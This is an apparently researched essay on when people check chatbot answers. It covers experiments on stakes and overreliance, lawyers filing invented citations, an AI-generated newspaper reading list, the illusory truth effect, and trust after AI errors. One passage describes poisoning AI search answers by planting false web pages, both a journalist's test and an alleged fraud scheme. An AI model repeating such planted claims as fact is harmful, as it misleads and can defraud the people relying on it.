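Finally, the formula holds only if a check always catches the error. If a check works only half the time, the break-even loss doubles to about $44. Checks may be that unreliable for some obscure facts. In the browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they got the right answer. The researchers had written most of the questions about topics on which web sources conflict.

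### What happens when money depends on the answer?

The reasoning behind the rule comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, although they did not write it as a formula. They argued that people choose to rely on the AI when the benefit of getting a problem right isn't worth the effort of working on it. Other researchers had explained overreliance as a bias in human thinking or as misplaced trust.

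In an experiment on incentives, 114 people had to find the right exit from hard mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher.

Making errors easier to see seems to have mattered more than raising the bonus. Some participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which had more than twice the estimated effect of the fiftyfold increase in the bonus. In a small related experiment, the display highlighted every place where the path went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this display accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

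Everything needed to solve a maze is on the screen, so a higher bonus can make it worthwhile to think harder. But thinking harder won't give someone a fact, such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum, if they don't already know it.

Newer experiments come much closer to trivial questions about obscure facts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in text online, and the model they used got almost all of them wrong. Participants got six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

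In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the results for participants who had access to the AI's advice.

| Experiment | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, 10 cents at stake | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
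| Advice on request, stakes explained once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Advice on request, reminder before each question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder before each question | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Even 10 cents made people somewhat more careful. They also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the version with reminders. In the last experiment, everyone saw the same kind of bad advice, so the rise from 7% to 14% suggests that people with money at stake were more willing to override it.

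But raising the stakes affected people far less than giving them AI advice did. Without advice, people in the experiment with reminders declined 32% of the questions when no money was involved and 41% when it was. With advice, they declined 2% and 8%. The stakes also barely changed the confidence of people with advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, theirs averaged 75.9 without money at stake and 73.5 with it, compared with 29.6 and 37.7 among people without advice.

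Most of the answers that people gave with the AI's help were not worth the risk. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and these participants were right about one time in six. They would have done better to decline every question, as would the large models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties for wrong answers.

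These are the best available experiments on stakes and obscure facts, but they don't settle whether people check AI answers more when more is at stake. Asking an AI for less advice is different from checking its advice, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure whether participants looked anything up. The possible loss was also very small, at 10 cents. By the cost-benefit rule, even if an error was almost certain, a check would have been worth at most 20 cents (the difference between losing 10 cents and gaining 10), enough to justify perhaps a minute of searching. The results can't show what people would do with $100 or their health at risk.

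### What do people say they do?

Surveys cover the larger stakes that experiments can't easily create, though they depend on people describing themselves accurately. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025, all of whom used AI chatbots at least once a month. Respondents could tick several reasons for double-checking an answer:

- 58.5% wanted to be sure of its accuracy for their own information.
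- 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it with others.
- 39.8% wanted to test how accurate the AI was.
- 38.9% checked because the subject was important or high-stakes.

The last figure seems low if stakes are the main reason people check. But it may understate the influence of stakes, since someone worried about a drug dose could have ticked the first reason instead. The second figure suggests that many people care about other people's losses, or at least about the embarrassment of passing on an error. If so, they check more than their own financial losses would justify.

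In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 people, only 14 always checked and 39 never did. These numbers may overstate how selectively people check, because the survey asked how often they used each of seven methods, such as looking online, asking an expert or comparing several chatbots. Someone who looks up every answer online but never asks a friend may not have counted as always checking.

Respondents also said that knowing when a chatbot was unsure mattered more for serious topics. Seventy-nine percent rated it as important for health and 77% for legal matters, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people trusted an answer about a drug dose less than one about a houseplant. However, most people have reason to be cautious on any topic, since 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month.

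*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a study in which people described their habits in their own words. Of the participants, 38% said they always verify a model's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter of all participants said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. One gave almost the whole cost-benefit rule unprompted, saying they were more likely to check if an error would have a large impact, if they knew little about the subject, and if the answer seemed illogical.

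Others said they check only when an answer seems wrong or strange. They may sincerely report that they check whenever they need to and still miss most errors about obscure facts, such as a wrong year for a museum.

### What do people do when someone is watching the browser?

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is one of the few that recorded what people did. Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. For each question, they saw a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time, and could use any other source. A button on the page opened a Google search for the question.

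Most people opened websites other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 of 199) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for only some questions. In the researchers' statistical model, people differed widely in how readily they opened such sites, but the question made almost no difference. People were also no more likely to open them when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants gave answers that the researchers classed as conditional checking, twice the number who opened websites for only some of the questions. A few of the 115 may have varied their use of AI tools instead, which the researchers counted separately. But the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on surveys in which people say they check when it matters.

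Participants earned 10p per question, whatever the question was about, so these results don't rule out an effect of stakes. Under the cost-benefit rule, participants had no reason to check one answer and not another unless it seemed more likely to be wrong. They did open more websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the rule predicts for a higher *p*.

The experiment does show that habits can be stronger than financial calculation. At the study's rate of £12.50 an hour, 10p is the pay for 29 seconds. Looking up which animals first recognized themselves in a mirror takes longer than that, so anyone who cared only about the money should have skipped nearly every check. The 82 people who always checked elsewhere evidently had other reasons, such as curiosity or a wish to do the task properly.

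The participants may also have been more diligent than usual. All of them had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and most of the people invited dropped out at that point. The search button also reminded participants to check, which chatbots don't normally do. People who ask a chatbot about a museum when they are at home and unobserved probably check less.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people factual questions about news and history, such as which gallery the Louvre thieves broke into. Checking was unusually easy because the answers were in short videos on the same screen. Some participants also had an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

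In that third round, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos without watching the relevant part, and 60% of those about longer ones. They got about 20% of those questions right, yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was honest or not.

Some participants did notice a problem with the deceptive assistant. For short videos, participants asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video in 7.9% of cases with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. The smaller rise for long videos fits the cost-benefit rule, because finding a detail takes longer in a five-minute video than in a one-minute one. However, Møller and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and two rounds of good answers had given participants reason to think that *p* was low.

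### Do warnings and sources prompt people to check?

A warning, such as the notice under Google's AI Overviews, might prompt people to check an answer when the stakes alone don't. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) tested such notices on 1,417 people in Germany, using questions about the 2024 European elections. In this conjoint experiment, they randomly varied the topic, whether the content was true, the sources cited, and whether there was a reminder to verify, to see which of these features affected people's choices.

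The reminders and cited sources did not significantly increase the chance that people chose to verify an answer, but the topic and the truth of the content did affect it. People were more likely to want to check an answer when they already doubted it, and less likely when it cited a highly credible source. Citing a respected source may therefore do harm if the source doesn't support the answer, as was often the case for the models in HalluHard.

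This is only indirect evidence about stakes. A wrong answer about an election can matter a great deal to a democracy, but the harm to one voter is hard to quantify, and an effect of topic could reflect interest or doubt as much as the harm an error could do. The closest measure of personal stakes was how relevant people found the topic, and its effect was inconsistent. Knor and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would have done, judging by the browser logs.

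More specific signals of doubt have mixed effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that marked a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail and logged when people clicked links or searched the web. With one of the displays, people clicked links 32% of the time, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty marks. One participant who saw that display said the AI had already summarized everything important. The marks seem to have made the answer appear more thorough, so that people felt less need to look further.

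*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for such effects in 489,283 real exchanges between users and chatbots. Expressions of uncertainty were the only feature of an answer that was clearly more associated with checking it than with challenging the chatbot, and the association was small. The data included only what users typed in reply, so they would miss anyone who used a search engine to check an answer without mentioning it.

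### Why do lawyers file invented citations?

Lawyers don't always check their citations, even when the stakes are high. Courts keep finding invented cases in their filings, although a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can lose the argument, pay a fine and damage a career. Looking up a citation is routine work, and lawyers have the training and databases to do it.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions, mainly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by an AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, so it roughly tripled in less than ten months.

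One of the most serious cases is *Payne v. The State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026. Charlotin's entry lists two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and attributes AI use to both the prosecutor and the judge. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. It also issued an admonishment, a six-month ban on appearing before it, and an order to take 12 hours of legal training. Everyone involved had professional reasons to look up the citations. An error in a criminal case can also harm the defendant, who has no say in whether the prosecutor checks.

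Of the database's 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The people without a lawyer may have had a great deal at stake, such as a home or a job, but they often lack access to legal databases and may not know how to verify a citation. Their cases are better evidence that checking is hard than that they were indifferent to the outcome.

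The total also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI for a filing and checked every citation. Those filings never produce a decision about invented cases. If lawyers used AI in a million filings, a thousand bad ones would mean that they nearly always check or that the AI was nearly always right. Courts are also unusually good at catching errors, since opponents and judges have reason to look for them. And the count would rise even if lawyers became more careful, if enough of them started using AI. So the cases show that lawyers don't always check when the stakes are high, but they don't show that stakes have no effect.

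A few public embarrassments did not stop lawyers from submitting unchecked AI answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the first widely reported case, in 2023, to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. But about 90% of the decisions that Charlotin had collected by the end of 2025 came from that year.

### Time pressure, trust and the difficulty of checking

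The cost-benefit rule suggests that if a person doesn't check even when *L* is high, either checking seems to take too much time or effort, or an error seems too unlikely.

Time pressure makes checking harder, because a lawyer with a midnight deadline has to give up something else to do it. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush. Hurry can't fully explain why people don't check, however. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident. Varying the time pressure and offering incentives did not eliminate this pattern. Charlotin's entries also rarely show how busy a lawyer was, and in one of them the lawyer blamed computer viruses.

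Trust makes people think an error is less likely. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, it was the strongest predictor of whether people opened ordinary websites, and more trusting people were much less likely to open them. Among lawyers, trust may come from the product's brand, since a lawyer might well assume that a legal research company's AI cites only real cases. But three of Charlotin's entries from late April 2026 involve specialized legal tools, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in such tools.

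A rough calculation shows how much the estimate of *p* matters. Suppose a lawyer would be fined $2,500 for citing an invented case, the amount in both LexisNexis cases, and checking her citations would take an hour worth $300. If she puts the chance of an error at 17%, her expected loss is $425 and she should check. If she puts it at 1%, her expected loss is $25 and checking seems a waste of an hour. Her expected loss is even smaller if she thinks nobody would notice the error. The calculation leaves out her reputation and her client's interests, which should make her check in either case if she gives them proper weight.

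The difficulty of checking is a weaker explanation for invented cases than for most other errors, because searching a legal database for the case name will usually expose them within minutes. It explains more when the case is real but the AI has misquoted it or misstated what the court decided, because the lawyer then has to read the decision to find the error. Many of Charlotin's entries involve errors of this kind, sometimes alongside invented cases.

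Chatbots often make checking harder than it needs to be for ordinary users. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the responses they examined attributed claims to some source, but only 1.33% included an explicit web address. A phrase like "according to experts" gives readers a reason to believe an answer but no quick way to test it. The maze experiments suggest that a display that makes mistakes visible at a glance could do more than higher stakes to get people to check.

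Misplaced trust seems the best explanation for the lawyers' behavior. They had a lot to lose and checking usually took little effort, so skipping the check makes sense mainly if they thought an error, or its discovery, was very unlikely. This is an inference from the rule, since nobody has surveyed the lawyers in the database about what they believed.

Trivial and consequential questions are also hard to compare because their answers aren't equally easy to check. Verifying an answer about drug interactions or filing deadlines often takes more effort than verifying the year a museum opened, and sometimes requires an expert. If people checked both kinds equally often, they might be ignoring the stakes, or they might care more about the consequential questions but find them harder to check.

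### What would a decisive experiment vary?

To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the questions the same. They could ask everyone about the same obscure facts and randomly attach a loss of 10 cents, $1, $10 or $100 to a wrong answer. To keep costs down, they could pay out on one randomly chosen question per person. They would use software to log every outside source people opened, as Yazan and colleagues did, instead of asking people afterwards what they had checked.

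Each person would need to see several levels of stakes, because the large differences between people who always check and people who never do could otherwise hide an effect on those in between. Under the cost-benefit rule, if people know that the chatbot is wrong 9% of the time and a check takes 20 cents' worth of time, they should start checking when a wrong answer would cost them more than about $2.20. If habit mostly determines whether people check, they should check almost as often at 10 cents as at $100.

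An experiment would have to vary the chance of an error and the time a check takes independently of the stakes. Telling only some participants the chatbot's true error rate would show how much of the failure to check comes from misplaced trust. A time limit, or a slower search tool for some questions, would show how much comes from the time checking takes. In another version, a wrong answer would lose a different participant's money, to test whether people check less when the loss isn't theirs.

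Money is a convenient way to set the stakes, but outside the laboratory people have to judge the stakes from the subject of the question. A second set of questions could test whether they do this by pairing a question about a year in a museum's history with one about a drug dose that takes equally long to look up, and attaching the same payment to both. If people checked the dose more often, they would be responding to the harm such an error could do in real life, since it could do none in the experiment.

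## What happens when an unchecked answer is repeated?

When someone repeats a wrong AI answer, the error reaches people who never asked the question and may not know that an AI answered it. In documented cases, such errors have got past professional editors, and chatbots have repeated false claims from web pages as fact. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe a claim more when they encounter it a second time. But there is little direct evidence on how often ordinary chatbot answers spread this way.

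### How retelling changes the stakes

The rule for checking compares *p* × *L*, the chance of an error times the asker's loss, with the cost of the check. If the asker passes the answer on and *n* other people act on it, each losing *l* if it is wrong, the expected loss to everyone is:

*p* × (*L* + *n* × *l*)

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a museum is free on Mondays, and he posts this in a neighborhood group. The answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, and checking it would take $2 worth of his time. He isn't planning to go, so he has no financial reason to check. But if 50 neighbors go and the answer is wrong, each has to pay $10 for a ticket, and they lose $500 in total. The expected loss is therefore $45, more than 20 times the cost of checking.

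Repeating an answer can also remove a warning. People who use a chatbot know that an AI wrote the answer, and they often see a notice that it can make mistakes. People who read the same claim in a newspaper judge it by how much they trust the newspaper. Suppose a reader expects a chatbot to be wrong 13% of the time and a newspaper 1% of the time. With a $2 check, the break-even loss is then about $15 for the chatbot's answer and $200 for the newspaper's claim, so the reader has less reason to check the claim in the newspaper even though it is no more accurate there.

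### How invented books got into a newspaper

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list of 15 books. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* reports that ten of the titles and descriptions were false or invented. They included *Nightshade Market*, credited to Min Jin Lee, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir. Both are real novelists, but neither had written such a book. The first real book was 11th on the list (Axios, *Sun-Times fallout*, 2025).

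Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, interviewed Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who produced the list. He had asked ChatGPT to help him find books to recommend and had not checked its suggestions, though he said he usually checks his sources. Looking up each title in a library catalog would have taken perhaps a minute. But Buscaglia freelanced late at night after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. If a piece at that rate takes an hour to write, another 15 minutes of checking cuts the writer's pay from $15 to $12 an hour.

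Buscaglia sent his draft to King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with comics, columns and special sections. He said it apparently accepted the draft without substantive changes. King Features told the Associated Press that it had a strict policy against creating material with AI and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. Unless someone checked the work, a writer could break that policy unnoticed. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia's material.

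The Sun-Times' circulation department had arranged to buy the 64-page "Heat Index" section to save money. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the newspaper, reviewed it, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Victor Lim, the owner's spokesman, said the company had wrongly assumed that King Features, which belongs to Hearst, would have edited the section. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which had bought material from King Features for more than 40 years, also ran the section without involving its newsroom.

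Buscaglia trusted the titles even though he knew they came from a chatbot. The newspapers made a different mistake by trusting a supplier with a long record, and they had no reason to think about chatbots. Readers of the Sun-Times knew even less, because the list had no byline and the section's cover carried only the newspaper's name.

The Inquirer had published the section on 15 May, three days before the Sun-Times. The error became public only after a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photo of the list on the evening of 19 May, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The writer Dan Sinker, whom Belshaw quotes, took the delay as a sign that readers didn't care. But most readers could not easily have noticed the error, since few people know every book by Isabel Allende, another author on the list.

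An invented book is also easier to expose than many other errors, because anyone who tries to buy it will fail. By contrast, a visitor to the museum in Bob Marley's home can tour all of it without learning that it opened in 1986, not 1987. Such errors could stay in print for years, so the errors that become news are probably unrepresentative of those that don't.

King Features fired Buscaglia, who doubted that his career would recover. The Sun-Times didn't charge subscribers for the edition and changed its policy so that editors review material from outside suppliers. Buscaglia lost far more than any reader did, but only because someone caught the error, so a writer who expects nobody to notice has little reason to check.

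Each reader lost little, but their combined loss could still have justified a check. The Sun-Times has a paid Sunday circulation of about 51,000. If 1% of those buyers spent ten minutes looking for a book that doesn't exist, they wasted 85 hours in total. Looking up the titles before publication would have taken about 15 minutes.

Some errors elsewhere in the section could have done more harm. Beres and Warzel found that an article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. The real Ellison runs his own company in the region and said he had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. A false quotation about hammocks is merely embarrassing, but one about a crime or a medicine could damage someone's reputation or health.

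### Do people pass answers on and say where they came from?

Researchers have recorded people accepting AI answers and, less often, checking them, but there is little direct evidence of what people do with the answers afterwards. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for some days after they use a chatbot and record which answers they repeat, to whom, and whether they mention the AI. About half of the chatbot users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they double-check answers before sharing them, but that is weak evidence of how often they share unchecked ones.

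Research on social media offers indirect evidence. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) argued that people often share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy, even though they care about it. In their experiments, the truth of a headline strongly affected whether people judged it accurate but had much less effect on whether they would share it. Asking people to rate a headline's accuracy first improved what they chose to share. Critics doubt that such prompts do much. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found a smaller effect when they repeated a related experiment with headlines about COVID-19.

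It isn't clear how far these findings apply to chatbot answers. Many false headlines look doubtful to anyone who stops to think about them, so a reminder about accuracy can help. For an obscure fact, a reminder would help only if it led someone to look the fact up. People may also have less reason to share a date in a museum's history than a headline that supports their political views.

Someone who repeats a chatbot's answer can preserve the warning by saying where it came from, but only if they remember. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this memory with 184 people in *The AI Memory Gap*. Participants came up with short ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each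 one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea was their own or came with help from the AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Participants chose between two options, so they would have been right half the time by guessing. They did worse than that with AI ideas they had put into their own words, because they usually remembered those ideas as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done.

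The last row of the table is the closest to what happens when someone reads a chatbot's answer and later mentions it in conversation. But Zindulka and colleagues tested ideas, not facts. Someone who reads that a museum opened in 1987 won't later believe that they made up the date, but they may forget whether they read it in a chatbot's answer or a guidebook. The experiment didn't ask participants to choose between sources like these, so it didn't measure how often people confuse them.

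Professional writers can also lose track of which words are a source's own. The journalist Vandermeersch summarized reports with AI tools and then wrote from the summaries. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of the 53 posts in his newsletter contained fabricated quotations, some or all of them generated by AI. He explained that he had used quotation marks where he should have paraphrased. His readers saw quotations attributed to named people, with no sign that he had worked from AI summaries.

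### Does repetition make an error more believable?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977 with statements much like trivia, such as the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. According to *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, participants judged a set of true and false statements, then returned two and four weeks later to judge sets that mixed old statements with new ones. They rated the old statements as more valid, whether they were true or false.

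Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

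The effect was larger for plain statements (0.41) than for news headlines (0.17). Researchers usually choose plain statements that participants are unlikely to know the truth about, and most chatbot answers about obscure facts are like this too. Rewording a statement didn't significantly weaken the effect, so repetition could still make a claim seem truer after several people have retold it in their own words. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

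Knowing the right answer gives surprisingly little protection against repetition. Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, and Ye and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge makes little difference in general. Political commitment also gives little protection, according to the paper *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Repetition moves people's ratings somewhat toward "true", which doesn't mean that they abandon what they know, and it doesn't reliably change ratings of extremely implausible claims.

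For most obscure facts, readers have no relevant knowledge to protect them. Whether they judge a claim's truth when they first read it probably matters more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect of repetition was 0.47 when people had simply read the statements at first, but only 0.10, which is consistent with no effect, when they had judged whether each one was true. People who ask an idle question about a museum are probably closer to the first group, because little depends on the answer and they have no reason to question it. The benefit of judging truth early also seems to fade after about two days.

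Higher stakes later may not undo the effect, since it has persisted even when researchers paid people for accurate judgments. General warnings also seem to do little. The effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 in studies that didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other features of the studies. This is further reason to doubt that a standing notice below every AI answer helps much.

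Signals that a particular statement was false worked much better. On average they reversed the effect, so people rated those statements as less true than new ones. Information about sources also helped, for example when researchers told participants that every statement in a female voice was false. But such information may work only if people recall it when they judge the claim, and people who repeat an AI answer may already have forgotten where it came from. Even if they remember, knowing that a claim came from a chatbot is a much weaker signal than knowing that everything a particular voice says is false, because a chatbot is usually right.

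The illusory truth effect may therefore make a repeated AI error somewhat more believable, but this is an inference from experiments that were mostly not about AI. In the museum example, someone might read the year 1987 in a chatbot's answer and later see it in a blog post by a person who had asked the same chatbot. The blog post would feel like confirmation, though both claims came from the same model.

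### How false claims become sources for AI answers

Chatbots that search the web can pick up false claims as well as spread them. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant one. He posted an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and described a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to people who asked about the subject.

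Germain also made up a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, Google's AI Overview named two of the invented officers. The models made these confident errors by repeating what they found, not because of gaps in what they learned in training. Presumably no other page discussed hula-hooping police officers. Germain advises trusting AI more on subjects such as Plato's ideas, where many sources agree, than on very specific questions.

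Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, later tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that said she had won a different hot dog contest, but the chatbot still named him as champion. He suspects this happened because other pages had repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, even a correction can help keep a false claim in AI answers. He was guessing about how the system ranks pages, though, and two joke articles are a very small sample.

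Believing that a journalist is good at eating hot dogs does little harm, but the same method works for false claims that cost people money. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used false information in Google's AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Whether a man plays football is a trivial question for most people, but it was consequential for a woman deciding whether to trust him with her savings, and she may have used Google to check his claim.

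Germain and the alleged fraudster set out to deceive the AI, but a loop can also begin by accident, when a model makes an error, someone publishes it, and a later AI answer cites that page. The reading list could have started one, since both newspapers put the section in their digital editions before removing it. A chatbot that searched for *Nightshade Market* in those few days might have found a well-known newspaper recommending it.

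In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes being caught in what he calls an AI-fueled feedback loop. He was finishing a story for the news organization ProPublica when a fictional website for a real company, combined with unreliable answers from Google, led him to think he had missed something major. One clue was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas. Elliott is an experienced investigative reporter, and someone with less time or practice might not have looked into the phone numbers.

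These cases show that chatbots can pick up false claims from the web, but not how often an AI's own errors return as sources. The nearest figure comes from a study, cited by Germain, of searches for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first. That shows how readily ChatGPT uses biased pages, but people may have written those pages without AI, and some of the companies may deserve their ranking.

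Researchers could measure the loop by recording many wrong chatbot answers about obscure facts, then searching the web for the same errors over the following months. They would have to exclude pages that already contained the error, because the chatbot might have learned it from them. They could then ask newer models the same questions and see whether the answers cited the new pages. A distinctive error, such as an invented book title, would still be much easier to trace than a wrong year, which several people could arrive at independently.

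The loop would also make checking less useful. Someone who looks up the museum year and finds three websites that all give 1987 would reasonably feel sure, but if all three copied the same chatbot, they are no better than one source. In October 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google now tells website owners in its guidance to check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, including titles and image descriptions. Following this guidance would stop many errors before they spread. But website owners would have to do the work, and they often lose little when a reader believes a wrong date. King Features' ban on AI also shows how little a rule achieves when nobody checks whether people follow it.

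## What do people conclude when they notice an error on an easy or trivial question?

People trust an AI system less after learning that one of its answers was wrong. Several experiments found that they lose more trust when the task would have been easy for a person, though the newest experiment on difficulty found no clear effect. The subject of the question seems to matter less. In the one large experiment that compared topics, a wrong answer about a houseplant lowered trust about as much as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

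### Why an easy failure looks like strong evidence of low ability

Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper who is equally likely to be able or weak. The two kinds of bookkeeper give right answers at these rates:

| | Able | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 98% | 80% |
| Hard question | 60% | 20% |

After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the bookkeeper is able. With even odds at the start, it is:

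P(able | wrong) = P(wrong | able) / [P(wrong | able) + P(wrong | weak)]

- After a wrong answer to an easy question, the chance is 2/(2 + 20), or about 9%.
- After a wrong answer to a hard question, it is 40/(40 + 80), or about 33%.

Able people rarely fail easy tasks, so most such failures come from less able people. After a mistake, the employer should also expect less of the bookkeeper's future work. The bookkeeper's chance of answering a hard question correctly was 40% before any mistake. It falls to 33% after a mistake on a hard question and to 24% after a mistake on an easy one. Correct answers are more informative when the question is hard. The chance that the bookkeeper is able rises to 75% after a correct answer to the hard question, but only to 55% after a correct answer to the easy one.

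This reasoning assumes that the same tasks are easy for everyone, but tasks that are easy for people can be hard for chatbots. A model that miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may still be very good at history. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good one gets 10% of questions wrong and a poor one 30%, however hard the questions are for people. After any one wrong answer, there is a 25% chance that the chatbot is good. Someone who applied the bookkeeper's figures would conclude too much from an error on an easy question and too little from an error on a hard one.

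Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. In their model, people assume that a task's difficulty for an AI is:

λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its true difficulty for the AI)

If λ is 1, people judge what is hard for the AI entirely by what is hard for humans. If λ is 0, they judge it correctly.

Projection misleads people more on some questions than on others. It is often a fair guide to factual questions, because facts that rarely appear in text tend to be little known and models often get them wrong. It works badly for counting letters and for the atomic weight of selenium, which is hard for people to recall but not obscure.

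### Do people judge easy errors more harshly, or just notice them more?

In experiments published in 2004 and 2006, Madhavan and colleagues had people search images for a target with help from an automated aid that sometimes missed it. According to *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, participants whose aid had missed several easy targets then trusted their own abilities over the aid's, even in complex images where the aid was right. Participants whose aid had missed only hard targets trusted the aid's abilities over their own. Trust followed a similar pattern when the aid raised false alarms over objects that nobody would easily mistake for a target.

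So the easy misses led people to reject the aid's help on the images where they needed it most. But this doesn't prove that they reasoned as the employer does. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to errors by automated agents, suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people notice an error more when the task is easy for them. Someone who notices more errors will think the aid is less accurate even if they give every error the same weight.

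The same doubt applies to the experiment in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), which had 225 participants. Each saw the output of one of five fictional programs that judged whether a sentence described a laptop or a jacket. Three programs were right 73% of the time and differed only in which sentences they got wrong. Some sentences were easy, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood, and others were impossible to classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

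Participants thought the program was least accurate when its mistakes were on easy sentences and most accurate when they were on impossible ones, where nobody could spot a wrong label because the sentence fit both products. Papenmeier and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to notice fewer mistakes on harder sentences. Participants also rated a program with no mistakes as less accurate when its sentences included difficult and impossible ones, perhaps because they mistook some correct labels for errors.

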